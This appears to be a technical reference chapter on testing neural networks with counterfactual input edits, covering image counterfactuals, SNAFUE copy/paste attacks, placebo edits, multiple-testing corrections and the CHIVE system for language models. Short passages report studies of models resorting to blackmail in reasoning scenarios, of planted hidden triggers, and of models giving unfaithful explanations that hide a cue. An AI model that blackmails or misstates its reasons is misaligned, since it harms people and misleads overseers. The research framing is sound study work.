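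In *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* (2019), Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues tried this on a classifier that labels faces "young" or "old". Their generative model could alter named attributes of a face, such as hair colour, baldness or glasses. They held the age attribute fixed, because the search would otherwise have simply changed it, and let the search change the other 12. For three women whom the classifier labelled young, the search found edits that changed the label to "old", and all three edited faces wore glasses. Liu and colleagues then found that, in the training data, glasses were much more common among people labelled old.

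This is a good lead, but the edits changed several attributes together, so they don't show that glasses alone would flip the label. An experimenter could test that by adding only glasses to new faces. The training data support the explanation but don't prove it, since a network doesn't necessarily use every pattern in its data.

More recent image methods mostly use *diffusion models*, which produce a picture by removing noise in many small steps. *FiRe* (2026) gives a short history. DiME used the classifier's gradients to steer the noise removal towards the desired label. ACE (unrelated to Guerrero and Rojas's method of the same name) began with an adversarial edit and used a diffusion model to make it more meaningful. FastDiME saved time by estimating the finished picture in one step, but errors in the estimate can make the gradients unstable, and the edits still spread beyond the part of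 the picture that matters. *MaskDiME* (2026) addresses this spread with masks based on the classifier's gradients, and needs no extra training. *CLEAR* (2026) also aims to preserve regions of the image, but uses a different kind of generative model, a latent flow.

All of these methods run a new search for each image. The alternative is to train a second network, a generator, that edits an input in a single run. Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021) did this for faces, heartbeats and census records in *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*. On the heartbeats, they compared their generator with an earlier method that searches for each input separately. The earlier method made smaller edits, with an average L1 size of 0.45 against 0.57, but its edited heartbeats still resembled their original class even though the classifier now assigned them to the other one.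 Many of these edits therefore looked more like adversarial perturbations than explanations. The generator's larger edits produced heartbeats that looked more like real members of the new class.

Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026) found in *AVCG* that their trained generator took about a thousandth of a second per record, while three search methods took roughly between a hundredth and a tenth. The generator also had to find edits that work on many slightly different versions of the network. This requirement helped its edits carry over to five new networks trained on the same kind of data. On a dataset of spam emails, edits from Schut and colleagues' search method reached the desired label 99 per cent of the time on the original network but only 77 per cent on the new ones. The generator's edits reached it every time on both.

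An applicant who follows a bank's advice would want an edit that still works after the bank retrains its model. Favoring such edits can be a drawback when testing a hypothesis about one particular network, because the search is then less likely to find quirks that only this network has. Retraining is still useful as a separate check on a pair's effect. If the effect recurs in the new networks, it probably comes from the data or the training method, and if it disappears, it was probably a quirk of the first network.

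### Features that people can recognise

A plausible image may still differ from its original in ways that are hard to put into words. Casper and colleagues (2021) therefore use a generative model to look for visible features that people can name. Their most successful version creates a patch that covers only one sixteenth of the picture. The algorithm adjusts the generative model's internal numbers so that the patch makes the network give a chosen wrong label. It tests each patch on many pictures and in many positions, so the patch can't depend on the details of one photograph.

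The patches also worked in the physical world. Casper and colleagues printed the ten strongest of 100 patches and photographed each beside nine objects, such as a banana and a backpack. The network gave the chosen wrong class an average probability of 0.31, though this varied widely between photographs. In the digital tests, pasting in an ordinary picture of the wrong class gave that class an average probability of only 0.0024.

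When the algorithm searched for patches that would make a bee look like a fly to the network, it produced coloured circles. This suggested that the network associates the combination of a bee and coloured balls with flies. But a synthetic patch could also change the classification through a hidden pattern, as pixel-level edits do. To test whether the circles were responsible, Casper and colleagues pasted a photograph of a traffic light, which also has coloured circles, into photographs of bees. They call this a *copy/paste attack*. A natural photograph is very unlikely to contain the same hidden pattern, so if it has the same effect, it is much more credible that the circles are responsible. In their main example, the network went from 55 per cent confidence in "bee", which left at most 45 per cent for "fly", to 97 per cent confidence in "fly".

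Casper and colleagues tried four such associations. In three, they limited themselves to ten natural patches at most, which makes luck a less likely explanation for a success. However, they show only the six photographs out of 50 in which the wrong label gained the most, so readers can tell that the mistake happens but not how often. A person also had to look at the synthetic patches, guess what they showed and find suitable photographs.

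Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated that part. Their method, SNAFUE, works as follows for a source class, such as envelopes, and a target class, such as cartons:

1. Train 30 synthetic patches that make the network mistake the source for the target, and keep the best ten.
2. Run these patches and 265,457 natural images through the network, and record the activations in its second-to-last layer.
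3. Select the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of a synthetic patch. Leave out any image for which the network already ranks the target among its ten likeliest labels.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the target's probability the most.

For each pair of classes, the last step takes 15,000 runs, while pasting every candidate into all 50 photographs would take over 13 million. Training the synthetic patches takes most of the computation, and the method needs access to the network's weights and activations. In the envelope example, the method showed that adding a cat makes the network label envelopes as cartons.

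SNAFUE's inventors knew of nine copy/paste attacks on the ImageNet photo collection, and SNAFUE reproduced all of them. They then ran it on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, pairing each class with the five that the network most often confused with it. Their success rate is the share of images that get the target label with the patch pasted in, minus the share that get it without the patch.

| Result | Similar classes | Clothing and traffic objects |
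|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50 per cent | 3,451 | 1 |
| Pairs of classes with a patch that worked on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

The last row is a weak test, because a patch that works on only one photograph in 50 is little evidence about the class. The third row comes closer to supporting a general claim. Patches cut from pictures of the target class itself reached the 50 per cent mark 10.4 per cent of the time for similar classes, compared with 6.9 per cent for SNAFUE's patches. The rates would probably be somewhat lower on new images, because SNAFUE chose its patches using the same 50 photographs per class that it used to measure success. Some patches also worked for an unsurprising reason, such as the pictures of African elephants that made the network classify a hippopotamus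 as an Indian elephant.

The same research group then hid triggers in a network and compared how well nine tools helped people find them. SNAFUE and the feature-level patches did best overall, and combinations of tools worked better than any single tool.

The more recent *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a diffusion model that lets users switch named concepts on or off. On a standard set of celebrity faces, its edits flipped at least as many predictions as those of earlier methods and stayed closer to the original pictures. People don't have to guess what changed, because they chose the concept. But the model also preserves correlations between features, so switching one concept may alter another that usually accompanies it, which would confound the edit. The method also can't reveal a feature that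 is missing from its list of concepts, whereas the synthetic patches could suggest coloured circles to people who had never considered them.

### When a search finds nothing

An auditor who searches for a damaging pair and finds none usually can't conclude that the network is safe, because the search may have missed one. On the spam data, one of the search methods that Duell and colleagues tested reached the desired label for only about 55 per cent of the emails, while their generator reached it for all of them. The first method therefore missed edits that existed for nearly half of the emails.

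Many searches fail because they look only nearby. Suppose we add a unit that contributes 6 × max(0, a − 1) to the network from the last section, whose logit turns downwards when a passes 0.7. From (0.5, 1, 0), the logit still rises to 0.4 and then falls to −0.2 at a = 1, but it now climbs to 1 at a = 1.3. A gradient search that moves a in small steps stops at 0.7, because every small step from there lowers the logit. It would report that no change in a adds 1 to the logit, although raising a by 0.8 does.

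Whether a local search succeeds also depends on where the reference input lies. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) ran the same search on several classifiers and found that results differed greatly between models with about the same accuracy. Replacing only the final part of a model changed the results but barely changed its accuracy. Two factors explained the differences: how close an input was to the boundary between labels, and how much real data lay nearby. A search may therefore fail because of the distance to the boundary, even if a slightly longer search would have crossed it.

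Each method also has its own blind spots.

| Method | Access to the network | Main cost | What a failed search may have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing by hand | Predictions | A person's time | Edits that nobody thought of |
| Transfer between real records | Predictions, plus a dataset | Comparing and testing records | Features and values that no template changes |
| Gradient search on the raw input | Weights, or many extra runs | A new search for each input | Edits that lie beyond a dip in the output |
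| Search with a generative model | Usually weights, plus the generative model | Training the generative model | Inputs that the generative model cannot produce |
| SNAFUE | Weights and activations | Training synthetic patches | Objects that are absent from the candidates or that the screening leaves out |

In SNAFUE's attempts with clothing and traffic objects, only one natural patch in 1,000 worked on at least half of the photographs. Casper and colleagues could not tell whether SNAFUE had missed better natural patches or whether no natural patch would work. The synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half of the photographs, so the network was vulnerable to patches of that size. Increasing the number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64 made little difference to the natural ones, probably because the synthetic patches were often redundant. Casper and colleagues warn that synthetic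 patches may not reveal every weakness between two classes.

A failed search can support a weaker claim if the experimenter draws the edits at random from a stated collection. If 300 random edits all fail, the experimenter can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the edits in the collection would succeed. This helps estimate how often ordinary variation causes problems, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who needs only one successful edit and will not choose it at random.

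To show that no pair exists, the search has to cover every permitted edit, which is feasible when there are few. A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a computer can run the network on all of them. If an edit may change at most two of the 20 entries, each reference input has only 210 edits to try. Rules and limits like those in *PACE* reduce the number further. A network that takes black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible inputs, so trying them all is impossible.

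It is also impossible to try every value of a number that varies continuously, but a proof can sometimes cover them all. In the example above, the logit's graph is made of straight segments that meet at a = 0.7 and a = 1. A straight segment is always highest at one end, so the highest logit for a from 0 to 1.2 must occur at 0, 0.7, 1 or 1.2. Running the network at these four values gives logits of −1, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6, which proves that no change in a within this range adds more than 0.6. If the range extends to 1.3, the same check finds the edit that the gradient search missed.

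The same reasoning applies to any network of ReLU units, since it is linear within each region, but the number of regions can grow very quickly. Twenty units allow up to about a million combinations of "on" and "off", and 100 units allow up to about 10^30. Formal verification programs therefore check many regions at once. They calculate an upper limit on the output for a large group of regions, discard the group if the limit is below the required effect, and otherwise divide it and repeat. This can determine whether any permitted edit has the required effect in small networks, and in larger ones if the permitted edits are small enough.

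The proof covers only edits that someone has defined mathematically. "No pixel changes by more than 0.03" is easy to define, but "any photograph of a bee beside another object" is not. A program could prove that no edit of the first kind changes the network's answer from "bee" to "fly", and the network might still make that mistake when a traffic light appears in the picture.

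## When does a pair mislead, and which checks catch the error?

Suppose a language model refuses a request in 60 per cent of runs, but in only 30 per cent after an experimenter deletes the word "urgently". Enough runs can establish that the drop is real, but urgency may still not be what makes the model refuse. The deletion also shortened the prompt, and the experimenter may have tried 100 deletions and kept the one with the largest drop. Most checks that catch such errors use further pairs of inputs.

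### Confounded edits

A *confounded edit* changes more than the factor the experimenter names, and such edits are hard to avoid in text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out that an experimenter can change a variable such as a patient's gender only by changing words, and the new words may have effects unrelated to gender. They gave 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient, to the language model DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9 per cent of the answers, while rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1 per cent.

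The rewording is a *placebo edit*, which is similar in size to the real edit but leaves the supposed cause untouched. Without it, a reader might have attributed the whole 14.9 per cent to gender. The sizes have to match because larger edits change more answers even when they preserve the meaning. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues asked a smaller model whether patients could manage at home. Paraphrasing 5 per cent of the tokens changed 6 per cent of the answers, and paraphrasing 60 per cent changed 14 per cent. To match the sizes, they measure the share of tokens that the real edit changes and have a language model write a paraphrase that changes a similar share.

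They used this method to re-examine MedPerturb, a study that reported that language models' answers change with a patient's gender and writing style. Four kinds of edit, three questions and two models gave 24 combinations. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers more than random variation between runs did, but only two of these effects exceeded the effect of the paraphrase. Checking against random variation is therefore not enough to rule out confounding.

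A placebo comparison can miss a real effect if the measure doesn't account for direction. Suppose a gender swap turns 15 answers in 100 from "treat" to "wait", while a paraphrase turns eight from "treat" to "wait" and seven from "wait" to "treat". Both change 15 answers, but only the swap changes them all in the same direction. Yang and colleagues found a consistent effect when they asked the model Qwen3-32B whether biographies described a professor or a nurse. Making the subject female lowered the "professor" logit relative to the "nurse" logit by about 0.5, but changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because most biographies were too far from the decision boundary for a shift of 0.5 to change the answer. The similar flip rates on the medical questions therefore do not rule out a gender effect there.

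Other edits need other placebos. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (Du, 2026) studies systems that retrieve paragraphs and give them to a language model to answer a question from. Adding missing paragraphs with relevant facts also makes the prompt longer, so the placebo adds the same number of irrelevant paragraphs. In one sample of wrong answers, the share corrected was 22 percentage points higher with the relevant paragraphs than with the placebo.

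An experimenter can also make several edits that all change the supposed cause but have nothing else in common. To test urgency, one edit could delete "urgently", another could move a deadline from today to next month, and a third could add that the user is in no hurry. The first shortens the prompt, the second barely changes its length and the third lengthens it. If all three lower the refusal rate, length is an unlikely explanation. Amara and colleagues, who study scores for each token's importance, recommend changing a single token where possible. They warn that changing the number or position of tokens can alter these scores directly as well as through the prediction.

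If a language model rewrites the text, its side effects may be consistent enough to cancel out. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measure how a *reward model*, a network that scores the quality of responses, reacts to attributes such as a positive tone. The rewriting model tends to correct typing errors whatever it is asked to change. Suppose a positive tone adds 1 to the score and correcting the errors adds 2:

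| Version | Tone | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | negative | yes | 0 |
| Rewrite | positive | no | 3 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | negative | no | 2 |

Comparing the rewrite with the original gives an effect of 3, while comparing it with the rewrite of the rewrite gives the correct answer, 1. Reber and colleagues prove that the second comparison is correct on average if the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction and if their contribution to the score adds to that of the tone. The first assumption fails if, for example, the rewriting model adds detail only when it makes a text positive, and the effect of the extra detail then does not cancel.

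Automatic checks can remove the worst rewrites before anyone runs the network on them. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes such checks for edits that change the gender of people in texts about lawyers and paralegals. Two of them require that the remaining gender markers agree with the intended edit and that the word count stay between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original. A text of 200 words could still grow to 260, so a placebo remains useful.

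### Implausible inputs

Sometimes the network reacts to the strangeness of the edit. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, observe that nobody can simply remove pixels from an image. Experimenters often black them out instead, which can bias the result. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a network that seems to base its prediction on the pattern of the masked areas rather than on what remains visible. Masking randomly scattered areas can change predictions more than masking areas in an orderly way, possibly because the scattered pattern adds misleading information. To check for this error, experimenters could place the same black squares on an unimportant part of the background as a placebo.

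A better edit replaces the feature with something that could plausibly have been there. For images, a generative model can fill the gap from its surroundings, which is called *inpainting*. For text, a language model can supply another word that fits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* favours inpainting or blurring for images but notes that there is no agreed best method.

Implausible edits can also hide an effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines language models that write out their reasoning before acting, in scenarios where they sometimes resort to blackmail. Replacing a sentence of the reasoning with one written by hand or by another model changed the blackmail rate relatively little. Replacements that the same model generated at that point in the text had much larger effects, and for some sentences they eliminated the blackmail entirely. The sentences written by hand or by another model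 often did not fit the surrounding text, and the reasoning that followed either did not build on them or quickly reversed their effect. A test with only handwritten sentences might have suggested that the reasoning hardly mattered.

### Redundant causes and interactions

An edit may have no effect because another feature does the same job. For the filter mentioned earlier, which blocks any message containing "prize" or "winner", a message with both words gives four cases:

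| | "winner" present | "winner" removed |
|---|---|---|
| **"prize" present** | blocked | blocked |
| **"prize" removed** | blocked | delivered |

Removing either word alone changes nothing, so two separate tests would suggest that neither word matters. Only the joint edit, which removes both, shows that they do. The four cases also give a measure of *interaction*, the extent to which the effect of one edit depends on the other:

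interaction = m(both edits) − m(first edit only) − m(second edit only) + m(no edit)

If m is 1 for a blocked message and 0 for a delivered one, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The interaction is zero when the effects of the two edits are additive.

Du tested 600 wrong answers under four conditions: no edit, adding missing facts, deleting irrelevant paragraphs, and making both edits. In 25 cases, either edit alone corrected the answer. In 89 cases, about 15 per cent, neither edit worked alone but the two together did. For example, when the question was where the creator of *Call for Help* works, the model's answer was "LockerGnome" both before and after the addition, "TechTV" after the deletion, and the correct "TWiT.tv" only after both edits. In another 27 cases, at least one edit worked alone but the combination failed. The average interaction would understate how common these patterns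 are, because positive and negative interactions partly cancel.

Testing every combination of cues soon takes many runs, since ten possible cues have 1,024 combinations. A test for redundancy that needs fewer runs is to remove all ten, check that the output changes, and then put each cue back alone. This takes 12 runs if the output has no randomness. It finds every cue that is sufficient on its own in the stripped input, but misses cues that work only in combination. If the network adds up its cues, measuring the logit may reveal the redundancy in even fewer runs, because the logit falls with each cue removed even where the probability barely changes.

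An interaction can also reverse an effect. The rival scorer from the start of this reference has a logit of 2ab − b + 0.5c, so raising a by 0.5 changes the logit by b. The edit adds 1 when b is 1, does nothing when b is 0 and subtracts 1 when b is −1. An experimenter who used only reference inputs with b = 1 would conclude that raising a always raises the score. Experimenters can catch this error by choosing reference inputs in which the other features vary and reporting the effect separately for different values of those features.

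### Selection among many edits

Suppose a model refuses a prompt 50 per cent of the time, and an experimenter tries 100 edits that have no effect on that rate. For each edit, the experimenter compares 30 fresh runs of the original prompt with 30 runs of the edited one, so each measured difference has a standard error of 13 percentage points. About five edits will appear to raise the refusal rate significantly in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The largest measured rise will average about 32 points. A reader who saw only that pair, with perhaps 11 refusals in 30 runs before the edit and 21 in 30 after it, would probably find it convincing.

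Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) warn in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* that methods that search for important features are prone to this "winner's curse". The curse also exaggerates real effects. If each of the 100 edits truly raised the rate by 10 points, the largest measured rise would average about 42 points.

Rauba and colleagues suggest one remedy, a stricter significance level. Dividing the 5 per cent level by the 100 tests increases the rise needed for significance from about 21 points to about 42. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at about 5 per cent, but the test would usually miss a true rise of 30 points.

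The less strict *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those reported. It uses each test's *p-value*, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. With five tests and a target of 10 per cent, the experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in order with 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60, the third is the last to fall below its cut-off, so the experimenter reports the first three findings. Using a single cut-off of 0.02, which is 10 per cent divided by five, would leave only the first finding.

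Neither correction removes the exaggeration from the winning pair's measured effect. To remove it, the experimenter has to run both prompts again and report only the new result. If the edit does nothing, the new difference will be zero on average, and with 30 runs of each prompt the chance of another rise of 32 points or more is below 1 per cent. In that case, averaging the old and new results would still give an expected rise of 16 points.

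A general claim about other prompts also needs held-out pairs, so the experimenter should set some reference inputs aside before the search starts. If the claim fails on those inputs and the experimenter revises it to fit them, they are no longer held out, and the revised claim must be tested on new inputs.

### Effects that the search inflates

Some exaggerations survive testing on held-out pairs. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) study one that comes from rewarding a method for large effects. They run a language model on two inputs, such as a favourable and an unfavourable film review, and copy part of the model's internal state from one run into the other. Copying all of the last state before the output has exactly the same effect as switching the input.

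Researchers often use training to find one direction within the state, then copy only that direction. A common training objective keeps rewarding larger changes in the output. In tests on 14 models, copying a direction found with that objective typically changed the output 1.64 to 3.00 times as much as copying the whole state, depending on the model.

Copying part of the change in a network's state can affect the output more than copying all of it. Suppose the state consists of two numbers and the output measure is their sum. Switching the input raises the first number by 1 and leaves the second alone, so copying the whole state adds 1 to the sum. Copying only the change along a direction that combines the two numbers in the proportions 0.92 to 0.38 raises the first number by 0.85 and the second by 0.35, which adds about 1.21. The excess depends on raising the second number, which switching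 the input doesn't change.

When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of switching the whole input, the direction's effect was typically within about 3 per cent of that target, so the excess came mostly from the training objective. The excess persisted on held-out prompts. On one benchmark, the direction whose training favoured large effects still had a larger effect than copying the whole state in 223 of the 224 cases where an excess was possible. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place.

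The numbers do not apply to edits of the input, where part of an edit can have a larger effect than the whole edit because effects cancel. For example, raising the original scorer's a by 0.5 and its b by 1 leaves the logit unchanged, while raising only a by 0.5 adds 1 to the logit, which is a correct measurement of the effect of a.

The warning does apply to searches that can combine input features freely. A gradient search over pixels may mix a real difference between two kinds of image with faint patterns that never vary in real images. The resulting effect shows how far an edit can push the output, which may be much further than ordinary variation in the feature pushes it. Such an edit can also work on held-out images, so success there doesn't rule out this error. A useful comparison is an edit that copies the feature's value from a second real input, without optimising anything. If the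 optimised edit has three times the effect, the experimenter should report both figures and use the smaller one to describe ordinary inputs.

### Two tests with plausible replacements

Burns and colleagues test which features contributed to a single prediction, using plausible replacements and controlling false discoveries. Their null hypothesis is that the output measure on the real input tends to be no higher than it would be if the feature had a plausible but uninformative value. They reject it if the real output is surprisingly high by comparison. A null hypothesis of no effect at all would be useless, because changing any input to a neural network usually alters the output at least slightly.

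The *Interpretability Randomization Test* (IRT) works as follows:

1. Run the network on the real input and record the test statistic t, which can simply be the output measure.
2. Choose a feature, or a group of features such as a patch of an image. Draw K replacements for it from a model of plausible values, given the rest of the input.
3. Run the network on each of the K edited inputs and count how many give a statistic of at least t.
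4. Calculate the p-value as (1 + that count) / (K + 1).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other features and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

If two out of 99 replacements give a statistic of at least t, the p-value is 3/100. With K replacements, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (K + 1), so testing many features requires many replacements for each one. With 100 features and a target of 20 per cent, a single important feature needs a p-value of 0.002 or less to be detected, which takes at least 499 replacements per feature. This is too slow if each replacement requires running a large generative model.

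The *One-Shot Feature Test* (OSFT) needs only one draw per feature:

1. Record t on the real input.
2. Replace each feature in turn with a single plausible draw, and subtract the new statistic from t to get a difference z.
3. Find the lowest positive cut-off at which (1 + the number of features with z at or below minus the cut-off) / (the number with z at or above the cut-off) is no more than the target rate.
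4. Report the features with z at or above the cut-off.

The method works because an unimportant feature is as likely to give a positive difference as a negative one of the same size. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The method adds one to the negative count, so if 30 features have a difference of at least 2 and two have a difference of −2 or lower, the estimate is 3/30, or 10 per cent. At a target of 20 per cent, the test cannot report fewer than five features, because the estimate would exceed the target even with no negative differences. It is therefore unsuitable for a claim about a single feature.

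In simulations with a target false discovery rate of 20 per cent, the actual rate was at most 14 per cent for the IRT and 21 per cent for the OSFT. The share of important features that the tests found varied much more. Both tests found over 90 per cent for a neural network with independent inputs. For a function with sharp thresholds and correlated inputs, the IRT found none and the OSFT found less than 3 per cent.

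Burns and colleagues also applied the OSFT to 222 hand-drawn patches in 50 photographs, and it selected 72. They prove that the target rate holds if the differences are independent, but differences for patches in the same photograph may not be. For a collection of independent photographs, their proof gives a looser limit, the target multiplied by the largest number of patches in any photograph. The photographs averaged more than four patches each, so at least one had five or more. A target of 20 per cent therefore gives a limit of 100 per cent or more, which guarantees nothing. The evidence for the OSFT on photographs comes instead from the simulations and from inspecting the edited images.

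Both tests also depend on a good model of plausible inputs. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the probability of the correct label from 0.970 to 0.052. Replacing an arbitrary patch of sky lowered it to 0.811, and the OSFT selected this patch too. The inpainting model had filled the patch with something unrealistic, so the poor replacement probably caused the drop. Burns and colleagues suggest using a separate model to filter out unrealistic replacements.

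A replacement can also be too close in meaning to the original. If a language model replaces "terrible" in a hostile film review with "awful", the predicted sentiment will barely change, and the test may miss that "terrible" matters to the prediction. The replacement has to be plausible without restoring the information the experimenter meant to remove.

Even with good replacements, a feature that the network uses may fail the test. If the feature *a* has a typical value, about half of the replacements will raise the scorer's output and half will lower it, so the p-value will be near 0.5 even though the scorer uses *a*. Both tests can also miss redundant features unless the experimenter replaces them together.

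### An order for the checks

Experimenters can save effort by starting with the cheapest checks, since a pair that fails one of them may not need the rest.

1. Before the search, write down the output measure and set aside some reference inputs. During the search, record every edit tried, including those that failed.
2. Read or look at the perturbed input. Discard it if it contains an unintended change, or if it could not occur where the network will be used.
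3. Run both inputs of the best pair again, with enough fresh runs to estimate the effect, and use only the new figure.
4. Compare the effect with that of several placebo edits of the same size. If the search optimised the edit freely, also compare it with a change copied from a real input.
5. Make the supposed change in other ways that share no side effects. If only the original wording works, limit the claim to that wording.
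6. Vary the other features to see whether the effect shrinks or reverses. If an edit had no effect, combine it with edits to features that might do the same job before concluding that the feature is irrelevant.
7. Write the general claim, including its population and threshold, and test it on the reference inputs set aside in step 1. If several claims reach this step, correct for the number of tests.

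## Does the method work on language models, and can its results be predicted?

An agent built on a language model can apply many of the checks in the last section to thousands of pairs, far more than a person can. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues, working at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, published CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), the system behind the parameter-renaming experiment described earlier. CHIVE looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model's responses and edits the prompt to find the cause. The researchers then used the results to test whether anyone, including the model itself, can predict the effect of an edit without running the edited prompt.

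### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

The system works in four stages:

1. Sample 30 responses to each prompt. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, rate how unexpected the behaviour in the responses is, from 1 to 5. Continue with behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30 per cent of responses, and fix the yes-or-no question that will measure each one.
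3. Let the investigator run 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures the change in the behaviour's rate.
4. Have a judge model score from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. For the evaluation data, keep investigations that average at least 8 over five judgements.

The screening stage took the most human effort. With written criteria alone, the screener flagged too many dull and similar behaviours, so Karvonen and colleagues revised its instructions repeatedly and added a pool of 185 examples.

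The causes CHIVE finds can be very specific. In one case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and when the investigator changed this to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

The randomNum(max, min) case shows how several edits can narrow down a cause. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9. Renaming the parameters a and b almost eliminated this error. The investigator also tried other edits:

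| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename both, to multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Rename both, to range and offset | 20% |
| Rename both, to upper and lower | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |

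Changing either name removes most of the error, so the error depends mainly on the two names appearing together. The names "upper" and "lower" still produce it in more than half of the responses, which suggests that the idea of two limits triggers the error in Gemma, not just the words "max" and "min". The error occurs even without the rest of the script.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. The comment lowered the error rate by 13 points, but with 30 responses to each version, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is about −7 to 33 points, so the comment may have helped considerably or not at all. The investigator also counted the request to find bugs as evidence against the idea that Gemma avoids mentioning bugs in order to seem helpful. But the request halved the error rate, which could partly support that idea. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations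 to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they label the claims in their tests using only the measured effects of the edits.

### Turning the experiments into claims

CHIVE produces up to two true and two false claims from each investigation, all using the same four-part template. Each claim gives the behaviour, its rate on the original prompt, the edit, and a prediction that the edit will raise or lower the rate by at least 30 percentage points. In the randomNum case, the behaviour is misstating the range, the original rate is about 87 per cent, and the edit renames the two parameters. Allowing either direction makes a claim weaker than one that names a direction, although in this case only a fall is possible because a rate of 87 per cent cannot rise by 30 points.

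A claim counts as true if the measured change is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15. The false claims are plausible, because each one comes from an edit that the investigator thought promising enough to try. The model that describes the edit is not given the result, so its description cannot hint at whether the claim is true.

Three filters then remove unsuitable claims. The first keeps only claims with a concrete supposed cause, which excludes vague ones such as a tendency to choose a certain name for a character whenever several story elements occur together. At this step, Karvonen and colleagues also balance the numbers of true and false claims. For the second filter, another agent makes the edit from its description, and the researchers keep the claim if the result recurs. The third removes confounded edits.

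| Step | Claims left for Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|
| All claims, from 1,408 investigations | 4,433 |
| Concrete cause, with true and false claims balanced | 1,637 |
| Result recurs when another agent makes the edit | 1,433 |
| Edit changes a single factor | 1,294 |

The second filter provides the best evidence that the method works on language models. Nearly nine in ten of the results recurred, even though the second agent did not have to use the same wording. None of the filters compares an edit with a placebo of the same size, but the edits that had little effect partly serve as placebos, since they show that the behaviour survives some changes to the prompt.

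The final set contains 29 per cent of the original claims and over-represents behaviours with clear causes, so accuracy on this set overstates how predictable the model's behaviour is in general. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their tests on all 4,433 claims and reached the same main conclusions, with scores a few points lower.

An investigation for the evaluation data costs about $1.90 in Opus charges, including $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for the five judgements. A run over 4,714 prompts costs about $3,300, excluding the cost of running the model under study. For training data, Karvonen and colleagues used fewer experiments, 10 responses per prompt and one judgement, which cut the cost to about $0.90 per investigation. They ran 28,330 of these investigations for about $26,000.

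### Simulatability and planted hints

If somebody claims that the parameter names mislead Gemma, an observer can infer that renaming the parameters should prevent the error. *Counterfactual simulatability* measures how well an explanation lets an observer predict a model's output on edited inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim described the idea in 2017, and *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defined it for language models. In that definition, a person sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, and either infers the output for a new input or decides that the explanation doesn't give enough information. A good explanation should apply to many new inputs and lead to correct predictions about them.

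Whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers depends on the choice of new inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example in which a model rates a hummingbird as heavier than a pea and gives the reason that the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. If the new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer who fully understands the explanation still cannot predict the answer without knowing what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

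An observer may also predict correctly without using the explanation, so Hase and colleagues proposed in 2020 to measure how much the explanation improves the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures this with both human users and language models as observers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

Researchers have mostly used *planted-hint tests* to study whether a model's explanations are *faithful*, meaning that they reflect what caused the answer. The experimenter adds a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and runs the model with and without it. If the model answers B only with the hint, the hint caused the answer. The experimenter then checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to unfaithful explanations in 2023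 by showing that models could reach an answer favoured by a cue in the prompt while giving other reasons for it.

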